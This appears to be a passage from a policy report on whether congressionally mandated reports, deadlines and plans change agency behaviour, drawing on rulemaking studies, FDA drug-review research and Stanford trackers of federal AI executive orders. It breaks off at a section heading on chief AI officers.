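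The lists then became largely the same each year because, the first Trump administration complained in *Elimination of Unnecessary Agency Reports*, Congress "has rarely taken action". For the 2021 budget it offered only a short list, built around reports that a Senate committee had already agreed to cut. The Biden administration's list for the 2024 budget, posted under the same title, had 53 proposals. Representative Grothman of Wisconsin gave examples in the House debate printed in the Congressional Record as *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024). A 2003 law still required the Commerce Department to report on licenses for business with Iraq. The Labor Department had to report on a college grant program that had received no money since 2014. The Federal Trade Commission had reported every year since 2005 that the ethanol industry was not overly concentrated.

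The ethanol report is harder to judge than the other two, because the industry still exists and could become concentrated. Like the fur report, it raises the question of whether a monitoring report that finds nothing wrong year after year means that the subject no longer needs watching, as Grothman argued, or that the risk has not yet arrived.

### The 2024 act

The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs acknowledged in *Eliminate Useless Reports Act* (2023) that the 2010 process "has stalled". Its remedy, the Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024, became law that December. Under the Act, agencies put their lists of reports to cut in their budget justifications, the documents they send to Congress each year to explain their funding requests. Appropriations committees have to work through those documents, so the proposals should be harder to miss there than on a website.

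OMB's *Public Reporting and Agency Submission Timeline* (2025) sets out what the lists under the act contain. An agency must name every recurring report it submits, state whether each appears on the House Clerk's latest list, and identify those it considers outdated or duplicative. For each of those, the agency recommends ending, changing or merging the report or sending it less often, and gives its reasons. It also cites the law or committee instruction that calls for the report and names the committees that receive it. It may include a cost estimate. The agency must send its recommendations to the Government Publishing Office within 60 days. OMB issued these instructions in August 2025, in time for the fiscal 2027 budget.

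The lists would fill some of the gaps in the delivery records, because the 2010 law never required agencies to publish their full lists. But the Congressional Research Service's *Proposed Changes to Statutory Process for Reexamination of Congressional Reporting Requirements* (2024) notes that the act asks for reports "submitted" by an agency. An agency could take that to exclude reports it owes but does not send. The act also appears to exclude one-time reports, which include most of the plans and studies that Congress orders on new risks. If two agencies share a report and one wants to keep it, neither may propose cutting it.

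The act does not itself end any reports, so an agency must keep submitting a report it has called useless until Congress passes another law. The Senate committee's version of the bill invited the chair and senior minority member of each committee to tell the agency whether they agreed with each recommendation. That would have created the first running record of which reports committees wanted. Congress dropped the provision before passing the bill, along with the earlier duty to consult the committees.

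### Whether managers use what they must report

A report can also have readers inside the agency. The 1993 performance law required agencies to set goals, measure their progress and report the results. Since 1997, GAO has surveyed federal managers on whether they use that information in decisions such as how to allocate resources. These surveys are the longest-running evidence on step four of the ladder, use in a decision, but they cover performance data in general rather than particular reports to Congress.

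GAO surveyed federal managers in 1997, 2000, 2003 and 2007. In testimony on those surveys, it said agencies had built a solid foundation of planning and reporting but had made less progress in getting managers to use it. The 2017 survey went to about 4,400 managers, and two-thirds responded, according to FEDweek. GAO found that use had generally not improved since 2013. Reporting had become routine without a matching change in decisions, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

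In the latest survey, reported in GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021), managers at a majority of agencies said they used performance information much more in 2020 than in earlier years. GAO judged in 2025 that agencies and OMB had made greater use of the information in decisions. The survey relies on managers' own accounts, and some may say they use the information because they know they are expected to. The rise also came more than 25 years after the law passed, so something other than the reporting requirement probably contributed.

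Regular meetings to review performance data may lead managers to use the data more. GAO averaged 11 questions from the 2017 survey into an index of use, and managers scored significantly higher when their programs were more subject to regular data-driven reviews, at which officials assess progress on chosen goals. The link does not prove that the reviews caused the use, because better-run programs may hold more reviews. Agencies have been slow to adopt a similar practice for their strategic goals. In June 2026 GAO found that three departments and agencies planned to carry out the required annual strategic reviews that year, while the State Department would not confirm that it planned to.

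Congress seems to have made little use of the same data. In a memo quoted by MeriTalk, OMB wrote that Congress had not held a hearing focused on performance data "for years", under presidents of either party. OMB had a reason to emphasize this, because it was justifying its decision to drop a section of its reporting guidance.

### The case for reports that few members read

Congress may intend a report for people other than its members. The Congressional Research Service lists outside groups, the public, other agencies and the staff of the agency that writes it. Examples from earlier in this report include GAO's analysts, who compared the 2023 homeland security review with the law line by line, environmental groups that went to court over a missing climate assessment, and a White House council that defended reports addressed to Congress. The emptywheel blogger adds journalists, who can request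 the documents under freedom-of-information law. The agency that writes a report is not a neutral judge of whether anyone needs it. In 2012, according to the blogger, the director of national intelligence tried to end a yearly count of people with security clearances, one of the few public measures of the size of the secret government.

Reports can also go unread because they are hard to get. *Revealing the Lost World of Government Reports*, by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes how congressional staff may have to telephone around for a report only a few months after it came out. POGO was arguing for the law that created the public repository. If access was the main obstacle, readership should rise as the repository fills.

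Writing a report may change the officials who write it. Humane Action (2014), the political arm of an animal-welfare movement, defended the fur report by arguing that it helped keep the customs agency focused on enforcement. Its best example is evidence against this, because the agency shut down a New York company selling dog fur in 2012 after a tip from the Humane Society. The Congressional Budget Office noted in 1995 that agencies would keep collecting much of the information even if Congress ended the reports. This suggests that officials find the data useful, but also that the mandate was not why they collected it.

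A stronger version of the argument depends on what officials expect. Allen Gina, a former customs official who worked on the fur report, told the Washington Post that reviewers read it closely because nothing was more embarrassing than a public question about a report they had not checked. An agency can therefore take care over a report that nobody reads, as long as its officials think someone might. Rust found out after one year that nobody was reading, and stopped. The effect should last longest where a committee or an outside group occasionally asks a question, even if it reads only a few of the reports it receives.

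There are many more arguments about why an agency's report might lead directly to a decision than documented cases in which one did. In two of those cases, somebody had a use for the document before it was written. The State Department's report on weapons proliferation had to name 23 persons before the government could sanction them. Congress ordered the president's 1997 list of wasteful reports, two senators turned it into a bill, and 131 requirements changed.

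The closest thing to a measure of how often reports lead to law is GAO's count of what happens to its own suggestions. GAO (2026) reports that it has asked Congress to consider more than 1,150 actions since 2000 and that nearly 80 percent of those items are closed. That share is an upper limit on how often Congress did what GAO suggested, because GAO can also close an item that nobody carried out. Unlike most agencies that send reports to Congress, GAO works for Congress, suggests specific actions and reports every year on those still open.

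## Statistical studies of deadlines and planning requirements

The dog-fur report and the State Department's sanctions list are single cases, and neither can be compared with a similar task that had no mandate. Statistical studies compare hundreds or thousands of tasks, some with deadlines and some without. Most cover federal regulations, or rules, and very few cover reports. Congress can set deadlines for rules just as it can for reports, but rules are far easier to count. Each rule has an identifying number, and agencies record its progress in the Unified Agenda, a public list that gives any legal deadline and the date of each step. Most studies measure the time from a rule's proposed version, on which the public may comment, to its final version, which has the force of law.

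### Why a simple comparison misleads

Comparing the average time for rules with and without a deadline does not isolate the deadline's effect, because Congress does not assign deadlines at random. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) found that deadlines tend to fall on the more important rules and that a handful of agencies receive most of them. According to the Congressional Research Service, only about 8 percent of rulemakings had a statutory deadline, yet the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone had more than 600 between 1987 and 2003. Rules with deadlines therefore already differed from the others before the dates were set, a problem researchers call selection bias.

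Averages for rules that agencies proposed between 1995 and 2008 and later finished show how much this can matter. Significant rules, meaning those with large economic or other effects, took 487 days with a legal deadline and 508 without, a difference of 21 days. Routine rules took 311 days with a deadline and 395 without, a difference of 84 days. If 60 percent of the rules with deadlines were significant, against 30 percent of the rest, the overall averages would be 417 and 429 days. That 12-day gap is smaller than the gap for either type of rule because the deadline group contains a larger share of the slower type.

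A researcher can correct for this by comparing only rules of the same type, significant or routine, and from the same agency. Agencies differ in how long they take even without a deadline, with such rules averaging 400 days at the Department of Agriculture and 817 at the Department of Health and Human Services.

The correction works only for differences that researchers can observe and record. Early comparisons could easily miss politics, for example. *A Race for the Regs*, a study of laws from 1995 to 2014 and rules from 1997 to 2014, found that Congress is more likely to set rulemaking deadlines when one party controls both chambers and the presidency. Agencies also finish rules faster in those years, so a comparison that ignored who was in power would overstate the effect of deadlines. Deadlines did speed up rules further under unified government, so political agreement does not explain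 the whole effect. Congress's distrust of slow agencies biases the comparison the other way, making deadlines look less effective, as it does for mandates in general.

Averages of finished rules also leave out the rules that agencies abandoned. Lavertu and Yackee (2014), in *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines*, studied rules proposed over ten years and found that agencies were more likely to finish the ones with a statutory deadline. Agencies would probably have abandoned some of those rules without a deadline, and these are likely to be the difficult ones. They raise the average completion time for rules with deadlines, which can make deadlines appear to slow rulemaking.

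### Sooner, but still late

Gersen and O'Connell estimate that a deadline speeds up a rule by around 100 days, a figure the Congressional Research Service describes as holding other things equal. The average rule in Gersen and O'Connell's data took 511 days, so the reduction is about a fifth. They call the effects modest, and for many agencies the reduction was small. Agencies in the same data met the deadline in only 27 percent of cases. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) cites their average overrun of 386 days, or 508 days for significant rules.

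A deadline can speed up a rule that still arrives very late. Suppose Congress allows 365 days for a rule that would have taken the agency 850 days without a deadline, and the agency finishes in 750. The rule is more than a year overdue, but the deadline saved 100 days. An agency may also meet a generous deadline that it would have met anyway. The share of deadlines met is therefore a poor measure of the deadlines' effect, and the same applies to delivery records for reports.

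That share also depends heavily on how the researcher counts. In *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, written for the think tank R Street, Atherley (2015) collected more than 4,320 statutory deadlines at 58 agencies from 1995 to 2014. Agencies met between 46 and 51 percent of those with usable records, well above Gersen and O'Connell's 27 percent. Atherley covered later years and made several choices that favored the agencies. If the Unified Agenda gave only a month, he assumed that the agency acted on the 1st and that the deadline fell on the 15th. Nearly 2,700 of the deadlines had specific information on compliance. He also left out cases with unclear information, which could move the rate either way.

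Agencies miss some deadlines mainly because Congress sets unrealistic ones. The Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, called for more than 400 rules within a year, according to Wu. By May 2023, nearly thirteen years after the law passed, agencies had written 224 of them, and not all of those were final. An agency that cannot meet a deadline has little reason to treat it as more than a sign of Congress's priorities.

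Agencies also misjudge how long their rules will take. Lavertu and Yackee compared agencies' published target dates with their actual finish dates. Agencies were more likely to publish a target for a rule with a statutory deadline, but those targets were less accurate, and agencies finished the rules later than forecast. Atherley reads this as evidence that deadlines lead agencies to promise too much. This is consistent with the finding that deadlines save time, since an agency can work faster than usual and still miss an optimistic target. The schedule in a mandated plan may therefore be less reliable than one that an agency chose freely.

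The wording of the order matters too. Haeder and Yackee (2022), in *Handmaidens of the Legislature*, expected agencies to act quickly when Congress expressly tells them to write a rule, and other influences to matter more when Congress gives them broad discretion. They tested this at the Department of the Interior. Fewer than 20 percent of statutes granting broad authority had produced even a draft rule two years after becoming law. The timing depended on the department's resources, its workload and statutory deadlines, but not on whether one party controlled the government. That last result seems to conflict with *A Race for the Regs*, though that study covers federal agencies in general rather than a single department. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, treat lateness as a management problem in which officials must balance political feasibility against their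 agency's capacity. On that view, a deadline changes which work an agency does first but does not add staff to do it.

### Court deadlines

Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80 percent of deadlines set by courts but about half of those set by Congress. He attributes part of the gap to enforcement. A judge can follow up on an order, but Congress usually has to pass another law, and courts have generally discouraged legislators from suing agencies.

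The comparison has its own selection problem. A court deadline typically comes after the agency has missed a statutory one, so the agency may already have done much of the work. The court also knows more about what remains to be done, and it can allow more time if an agency acting in good faith could not meet the original date. Some of the 30-point gap would therefore exist even if the threat of court enforcement had no effect.

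Enforcement still matters. The Endangered Species Act lets outsiders petition the Fish and Wildlife Service to protect a species and sets deadlines for the agency's response. The campaign group WildEarth Guardians sued so often over missed deadlines that the agency settled and agreed to a plan for setting priorities. Atherley counts this as a deadline that worked, because Congress had given outsiders a way to oversee the agency on Congress's behalf, much like McCubbins and Schwartz's fire alarms. Mandated reports rarely have such a group behind them. Often a missing document harms only Congress, so nobody else can sue.

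### What agencies drop to save time

Agencies can save time by skipping steps. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies were more likely to issue rules with deadlines as interim final rules, which can take legal effect before the agency has considered public comments. Such a rule can still be good, but outsiders have less chance to point out mistakes before it binds them. Atherley's tally counts an interim final rule as meeting the deadline, even if the agency put off public comment.

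The law limits how far agencies can cut corners to meet a deadline. They may skip public comment when they have "good cause", but the Congressional Research Service notes that a statutory deadline alone does not qualify. Courts have allowed it where the deadline was very tight and the statute particularly complicated. Judges seem less willing to lower their standards for the substance of a rushed rule. Gersen and O'Connell reported that some courts do so, but Wu searched appellate decisions up to March 2024 and found only two of 103 in which a court might have done so because the agency was hurrying to meet a deadline. A rushed rule therefore still has to survive a lawsuit, whereas agencies seldom have to worry about lawsuits over the quality of a strategy and can cut more corners when writing one.

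Deadlines also shorten internal checking. Porat summarizes two relevant studies in *Deadlines and Comprehensive Regulations*. McLaughlin and Ellig found that the White House office that reviews regulations spent less time on rules with deadlines. Shapiro and Morrall scored about a decade of the EPA's economic analyses based on features such as a discussion of every alternative. Analyses scored higher when the agency had more time to write them and the White House had more time to review them. Neither result proves that haste weakens analysis, because agencies may spend longer on rules that they already take more seriously. But both fit Gersen and O'Connell's worry that deadlines speed up rulemaking partly by reducing its quality.

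### Drug reviews at the Food and Drug Administration

The most direct evidence on quality comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where researchers can see what happened after each decision. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency agreed to decide on applications within set times. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. This fall can't be attributed to the deadlines alone, because the money for reviewers arrived at the same time. No law forces the agency to meet the deadlines, but the fees expire unless Congress renews them every five years, so the agency has a strong reason to try.

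*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) instead examined when decisions fell within the review period. If deadlines made no difference, approvals should be spread fairly evenly across the months, but after the commitments began, they bunched in the last weeks before the deadline. The number of reviewers does not jump in those weeks, so extra staff cannot explain the bunching. This pattern is stronger evidence than any comparison of averages that the deadline itself changed behavior.

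They then compared drugs that the FDA had approved in the two months before the deadline with drugs approved at other times. As first published, the odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the pre-deadline drugs, and the odds that it would later carry the agency's most serious type of warning were 4.4 times as high. These estimates were very uncertain. The plausible range for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to almost 28 times, because few drugs are ever withdrawn and one or two more cases could change the estimate substantially.

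Agency staff disputed the data in a letter to the same journal, which is a reason for caution about the first figures. Selection could also make drugs approved just before the deadline riskier, even if deadline pressure adds no risk. Reviewers approve easy drugs early, while a drug with worrying test results may take until the last week even on a relaxed schedule. Drugs that took the same number of months to approve before the deadlines existed provide a check. If they show no unusual safety problems, hard cases alone are an unlikely explanation.

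Grabowski and Wang (2008), in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, reached a different answer. They found no sign that faster reviews led to more serious side effects after accounting for features of the drugs, such as novelty. But they studied the length of a review, while Carpenter studied its last weeks, and a short review that ends comfortably may be safer than a long one that ends in a rush. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and another group of colleagues again found that approvals bunched before the deadline and that drugs approved just before it had more safety problems. Records from the FDA's outside advisory committees suggested that the deadlines had cut into discussion late in the review.

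Porat also describes work by Carpenter and Grimmer, who concluded that deadlines made the agency more likely to approve drugs it should have rejected and led it to delay other work. The evidence for bunching looks solid. The link to drug safety is plausible and has appeared in more than one analysis, but its size remains uncertain. Faster reviews also bring good drugs to patients sooner, a benefit that counts of withdrawals leave out.

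Officials who must publish a strategy by a fixed date face similar pressure. If two departments still disagree about who should lead in an emergency, the quickest way to finish is to write a sentence vague enough for both to accept. The harm from a drug approved too early may eventually show up in hospital records, but a vague sentence in a strategy may do no visible harm until the emergency comes.

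### Whether planning improves performance

Other studies examine whether organizations that plan perform better. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) is a meta-analysis that pools 87 correlations from 31 earlier articles on companies and public bodies in the United States and elsewhere. It found a moderate positive correlation between planning and performance. The correlation was strongest in studies that measured performance as effectiveness, meaning whether the organization achieved its goals, and in studies that measured planning as a formal process.

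Formal planning involves studying an organization and its surroundings, setting goals and choosing how to reach them. An organization can have a plan without doing any of this, for example by hiring a consultant to write one or by updating the dates on the last edition. The meta-analysis supports the planning process but gives much less support to a law that only requires a document, because Congress can check that the document exists but not how officials arrived at it.

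Selection bias is a serious problem here as well. A well-run organization with spare staff and a capable head is more likely both to plan carefully and to perform well. Suppose half the agencies in a group plan carefully because they are well run, and they outperform the rest. If Congress then orders the other half to write plans, those agencies will still have the same managers and staff shortages, so the earlier gap does not predict how much they will gain. Success could also lead to planning, since an agency that is meeting its goals finds it easier to think about the next ones. Pooling 31 articles makes the average correlation more precise but does not remove a bias that many of them share.

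The 2010 performance law required agencies to choose priority goals, hold regular reviews of progress, and publish plans and data. *Performance Management Routines That Work?* (Moynihan and Kroll 2016) argued that earlier reforms had set up routines for producing and circulating data, while this law set up routines for using it. In a survey, federal managers who were more involved in the new routines also reported using performance data more, much as GAO found with its own index of use. Because the managers described both their involvement and their use of data, an enthusiastic manager could score high on both even if the routines had changed nothing. Using data more also doesn't necessarily improve results.

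Even so, the finding points to a more specific test for a mandated strategy, which is whether officials have to meet every three months and explain to someone senior why a goal is slipping. Such meetings make the strategy part of their work. If nothing is scheduled before the next edition of the strategy, the mandate has so far produced only a document.

### Reporting requirements and rare events

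Very few quantitative studies measure the effect of congressional reporting requirements, in large part because data are lacking and mandated reports have no equivalent of the Unified Agenda. Zvenyach's matching exercise of July 2026 counts copies in a repository, and GAO's 2026 audit of international agreements counts late notices. Neither compares what agencies did with and without a reporting requirement. Feinstein's work on oversight hearings uses a closer method, but hearings, unlike reports, put officials in a room with legislators.

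The 1995 law that ended many periodic reports could be used as an experiment. A researcher could compare reports that lapsed in 2000 with similar ones that continued, and check whether the agencies kept inspecting, counting or hiring at the same rate. The comparison would have to exclude reports that Congress passed laws to save, since someone cared enough about those subjects to act. A better comparison would use reports that lapsed or continued depending on whether they happened to appear on the House Clerk's 1993 list, because an omission by the Clerk has little to do with how an agency behaves.

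Even with better records, the effect of planning for emerging risks would be hard to measure because failures are rare. Suppose an agency has a 10 percent chance each year of badly mishandling an outbreak without a good plan and a 5 percent chance with one. Over twenty years, it can expect two failures without the plan and one with it. By luck alone, though, it has a 39 percent chance of one failure or none without the plan, and a 26 percent chance of two or more with it. Twenty years of records would therefore often fail to show that the plan had halved the danger. The FDA approves many drugs and can follow each one for years, yet the range for its rarest outcome ran from 1.3 to almost 28.

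Researchers can measure earlier steps instead, such as whether an agency filled posts, signed supply contracts or ran an exercise. These steps happen often enough to compare across agencies, but researchers must check separately whether they improve a real response. The speed of these steps is the easiest thing to measure, but studies of rules show that it can be misleading. Gersen and O'Connell point out that an agency with limited resources meets a deadline partly by moving people from work that has none. For a new risk, that work may include laboratory monitoring or staff training that the strategy depends on. A study that counted only tasks with deadlines would record this shift as an improvement.

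## Line-by-line tracking of federal AI orders, 2019 to January 2025

Mandated reports have no equivalent of the Unified Agenda, but a group at Stanford University built a substitute by hand for artificial intelligence (AI). The group went through one law and three executive orders line by line, listed each duty, and searched for public evidence that the agencies had carried it out. Many of the duties end in a document, so the results mainly measure whether agencies delivered what was ordered, though a few deliverables also brought equipment, offices or rules.

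### How a requirement tracker works

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, split the text into separate instructions, which usually contain the word "shall", as in "shall publish" or "shall review". For each one they record the responsible official or agency, the required product or result, and any deadline. They also sort the instructions into dated duties, which require a document or result by a fixed time; open-ended duties, which require one but set no date; and ongoing duties, such as pursuing an objective, which often have no product that anyone could check.

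The researchers then looked for evidence that agencies had complied. For documents that agencies had to publish, they tried the web address where the document belonged, searched the agency's site and the wider web, and checked AI.gov, the government's AI website. They gave each duty one of three scores. "Implemented" means the agency did what the text required, even if late. "Not implemented" means a deadline passed with no public evidence that the agency had acted, or public information strongly suggested a failure. "Not known" covers duties that outsiders could not judge, often because the agency did not have to publish anything. In ambiguous cases, the researchers assumed that the agency was making a good-faith effort.

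For the executive order of October 2023, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) kept a public spreadsheet and changed the scoring. According to its *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order*, a duty counts as implemented only if there is enough evidence apart from the White House's own fact sheets. A duty is "in progress" if the agency has done part of it, if how much progress it has made is unclear, or if the work has to continue. Otherwise it is "not verifiably implemented". The spreadsheet has separate columns for the status according to the White House, the responsible agency and outside evidence, so readers can see where they differ.

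"Not known" and "not verifiably implemented" mean only that outsiders found no proof of implementation. In January 2024, for example, the White House announced that nine agencies had given the Department of Homeland Security their assessments of AI risks. The department did not release the details, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) accepts that full disclosure could have endangered national security. Other gaps are harder to excuse. The White House's fact sheet was the only specific evidence that the Department of Transportation had set up a working group on AI, so people outside the government could not tell whether the group was meeting regularly.

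The label "implemented" has the opposite weakness, since it can be applied to an empty document. The Department of Energy published a required plan on regulating AI with "None" written in every section. Lawrence and colleagues noted this but still counted the plan as published.

### The 2022 study

*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (Stanford HAI, December 2022) presents the Stanford group's first results, which cover three measures from President Trump's first term. Executive Order 13859, from February 2019, promoted AI research and told agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Executive Order 13960, from December 2020, set principles for the government's own use of AI and required agencies to publish yearly inventories of those uses. The AI in Government Act, which Congress passed the same month, required guidance from OMB, a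 job category for AI specialists from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), and an AI center at the General Services Administration.

The researchers searched in October and November 2022 and confirmed that agencies had carried out 12 of 45 duties (27 percent). Agencies had failed to carry out seven (16 percent), and the researchers could not establish the status of the other 26 (58 percent). The true share could be anywhere from 27 to 84 percent, depending on how many of those 26 duties agencies had carried out. The paper's main text gives 11 confirmed duties, but its detailed tables add up to 12.

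Regrouping the same results by whether a duty had a deadline shows what a date changes.

| Type of duty | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated | 7 | 12 | 7 | 26 |
| Undated | 5 | 14 | 0 | 19 |

Agencies verifiably carried out 27 percent of the duties with deadlines and 26 percent of those without. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) reports that duties with deadlines in the earlier executive orders scored considerably higher than the rest. In the two orders alone, the shares are 32 percent (7 of 22) and 24 percent (4 of 17), but that gap amounts to about two duties and disappears once the Act is included. The difference is clearer among the failures, all seven of which had deadlines, because nobody can show that an agency missed a duty with no date.

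Some requirements counted as implemented were met very late. OMB issued its guidance on regulating AI more than a year after the deadline, and a report to the president on cloud computing for AI research arrived about 16 months late.

The Act's worst results were on its four duties with deadlines, none of which agencies met. OMB did not issue the guidance on federal use of AI that was due in October 2021, so other agencies could not write their plans for following it, due in April 2022. OPM did not meet the other two duties, which were to send Congress a plan for the AI job category by May 2021 and, by July 2022, to create the category and estimate how many AI workers each agency needed.

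### Agency plans and inventories

The researchers looked more closely at two duties that applied to many agencies. Executive Order 13859 required agencies with regulatory powers to publish AI plans, which were due in May 2021. By November 2022 the researchers could find plans from only five of 41 agencies. The Department of Health and Human Services published a detailed plan that identified 11 laws giving it some authority over AI, 10 barriers to the technology's use and four regulatory actions it was planning. The Department of Transportation, whose agencies regulate aircraft and cars, published no plan.

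The 41 agencies were the researchers' best guess at which ones had to write a plan. The order left that decision to a White House committee, which published no list. The researchers asked one of its members and got no answer. The accuracy of any compliance percentage therefore depends on this guess, just as it depends on the Clerk's list when counting reports.

Of 220 agencies that Executive Order 13960 appeared to cover, 168 (76 percent) had neither published an AI inventory nor appeared in their parent department's. Many of them may have had no AI to report, but of 49 agencies that an earlier study had found using or experimenting with AI, 23 (47 percent) had published no inventory.

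The published inventories were also uneven. Customs and Border Protection left out the facial recognition system it uses on travelers, even though it had built a public website about the system. The Commerce Department listed 49 AI uses, 36 of them from NOAA, the weather and oceans agency. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reported none, although the earlier study had found some there.

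After the study came out, at least eight agencies published an inventory or a statement that they had nothing to list. The Stanford group suggests that its findings may have helped prompt this, which is plausible and would fit the fire-alarm theory of oversight. But in the same month Congress wrote the inventory requirement into a defense authorization act, which could also explain the response.

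GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) examined the same duties a year later with better access, drawing on interviews with officials and the inventories that agencies had sent to OMB as well as the public ones. It covered 23 of the 24 largest agencies, leaving out the Defense Department. Twenty reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, of which only about 200 were already in operation, and the other three reported none. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors, and two listed systems that the agencies later decided were not AI. Ten of the 23 agencies had met every requirement specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt.

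GAO's findings support some of the harshest scores in the Stanford study. In late 2023 OMB still had not issued the guidance due two years earlier, and OPM had no AI job category. The White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to write AI plans. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

The inventories later grew, listing more than 3,600 uses at 41 agencies by 2025, according to Digital Government Hub's (2026) summary of a Brookings Institution study. Agencies were using more AI by then, so the increase does not show how much their reporting improved.

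### Why agencies fell short

Lawrence and colleagues blame a lack of capacity, made worse by vague orders. Agencies had too few technical staff and committed leaders. In 2020, by one estimate they cite, fewer than 2 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into government. The orders did not make clear which agencies they covered, and their definition of AI could cover almost any system that performs a cognitive task. When an agency published no inventory, the public could not tell whether it was using no AI or ignoring the order.

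The evidence for vagueness is strong, because the researchers themselves could not work out who had to comply, and GAO later found why. The evidence for weak capacity is less direct, because the researchers inferred from missing documents that agencies lacked people to write them. The Department of Energy doesn't fit that explanation well. One of its offices had advertised more than 60 AI projects, so the department had staff who understood the technology, yet it wrote "None" throughout its plan. That answer may have been partly correct, though, because the plan covered regulation of AI in the wider economy rather than the department's own projects.

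The study also raises explanations that have little to do with capacity. Agencies may put less effort into an order they expect the next president to drop, and Trump signed Executive Order 13960 weeks before he left office. They may also comply when it helps them. NOAA's long list could have shown Congress why the agency needed money for AI, and NOAA did receive more. The study does not test these explanations against each other, but more staff would not change the incentives behind them.

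### The 2023 order: White House claims and outside checks

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Stanford HAI counted 150 duties in it, assigned to more than 50 federal bodies. About 72 percent had deadlines, nearly all within a year. The safety section had the highest share of duties with deadlines, at 90 percent, compared with half in the sections on workers and privacy. The largest group of duties, 21, concerned hiring people with AI skills. GAO says the order has more than 100 requirements. The total depends on how finely a tracker divides the text, so percentages from different trackers are only roughly comparable.

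Ninety days after the AI executive order, the White House announced that agencies had met every deadline so far, as Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* reported. The White House made the same claim at 180 days, and Stanford HAI checked both claims.

| | Duties the White House reported complete | Confirmed | In progress | No conclusive proof |
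|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 21 | 11 (52 percent) | 8 (38 percent) | 2 (10 percent) |
| 180 days | 69 | 49 (71 percent) | 11 (16 percent) | 9 (13 percent) |

The table covers only duties that were already due. Across the whole order, agencies had carried out 54 of the 150 duties by the 180-day update, and another 25 were in progress.

These gaps do not show that the White House was wrong. If duties in progress are included, Stanford HAI found outside evidence for 90 percent of the claims at the first check and 87 percent at the second. The rise from 52 to 71 percent therefore reflects a larger share of finished work rather than more claims with evidence. Some of the disagreement was also about what counted as finished. The White House could point to a government-wide "surge" in hiring AI specialists, with new hiring powers and a shared job listing for data scientists. Stanford HAI scored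 the surge as in progress because nobody had said how many people had been hired.

In July 2024 the White House announced that agencies had met all of that month's deadlines too, according to Axios. Stanford HAI had last updated its scores in June, so they cannot be used to check that claim.

GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) reported a better result, finding that agencies had fully implemented all 13 requirements it examined from the order. "Rarely for GAO, we had no recommendations," Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, told MeriTalk.

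The 13 requirements were a favorable selection. GAO chose ones that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had clear deliverables. Several asked agencies to set up a council or a task force. Two asked officials only to "consider" something, such as giving priority to AI projects when awarding money from a technology fund, and an official can do that and still decide against it. One deliverable, a framework for approving new technology on government cloud systems, was due in January 2024 and came out on June 27, but GAO still scored it as fully implemented. GAO also had the advantage of access to internal documents, so it could check whether an agency had met a requirement even when the agency had published nothing. By the time GAO next reported on federal AI requirements, in September 2025, President Trump had revoked the order.

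### Four deliverables on the ladder

The scores treat all duties as equal, but some led much further up the six-step ladder than others.

**Guidance for AI developers.** The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory, 270 days to write a companion to its existing guide on managing AI risks, covering generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. NIST asked for public comments in December 2023 and published a draft in April 2024. According to Axios, it had published the guidance by the July deadline. This puts the companion at step two, delivered on time. Companies choose whether to follow NIST's guide, so any further effect depends on whether they changed what they did because of the companion, which the tracker does not measure. The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, also set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute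 within NIST to support this and other work under the order. The institute belongs at step five because it gave the government people and an organization it had not had before.

**A rule for cloud companies.** The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report when foreign customers used their computers to train powerful AI models. The department proposed the rule in January 2024. The White House correctly counted the duty as complete, because the order asked only for a proposal, but the proposal did not oblige any cloud company to report anything.

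**Reports from AI companies.** The Commerce Department also had 90 days to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training, security and safety test results. The department relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over industry for national defense. The White House said companies "now must share" this information, and the commerce secretary described a survey that would collect it. Stanford HAI still scored the duty as in progress at the end of May 2024, because the department had not said which companies had to comply. Full implementation would also mean collecting and assessing the information continually, while companies, lobbyists and members of Congress were objecting. A working system would be at step five, since it would give officials facts about new models that they previously had no right to demand. The public evidence that it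 worked consists mostly of officials' statements.

**Computing power for researchers.** The National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024 with 10 other agencies and 25 partners outside government. The program gives researchers access to computers and data they could not otherwise afford. By July, more than 80 research teams had received access, according to Axios. This is a clear step-five result that outsiders could confirm, because the resource had its own website and its partners also announced it. But the administration had set up a task force in 2021 to plan the resource, so the order may have hastened a project that was already under way.

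Stanford HAI's rules would give a finished proposal and a working computing program the same score. Readers can see how far each deliverable went from the 150 lines of its tracker, but not from the percentages alone.

### Chief AI officers, compliance plans and budgets

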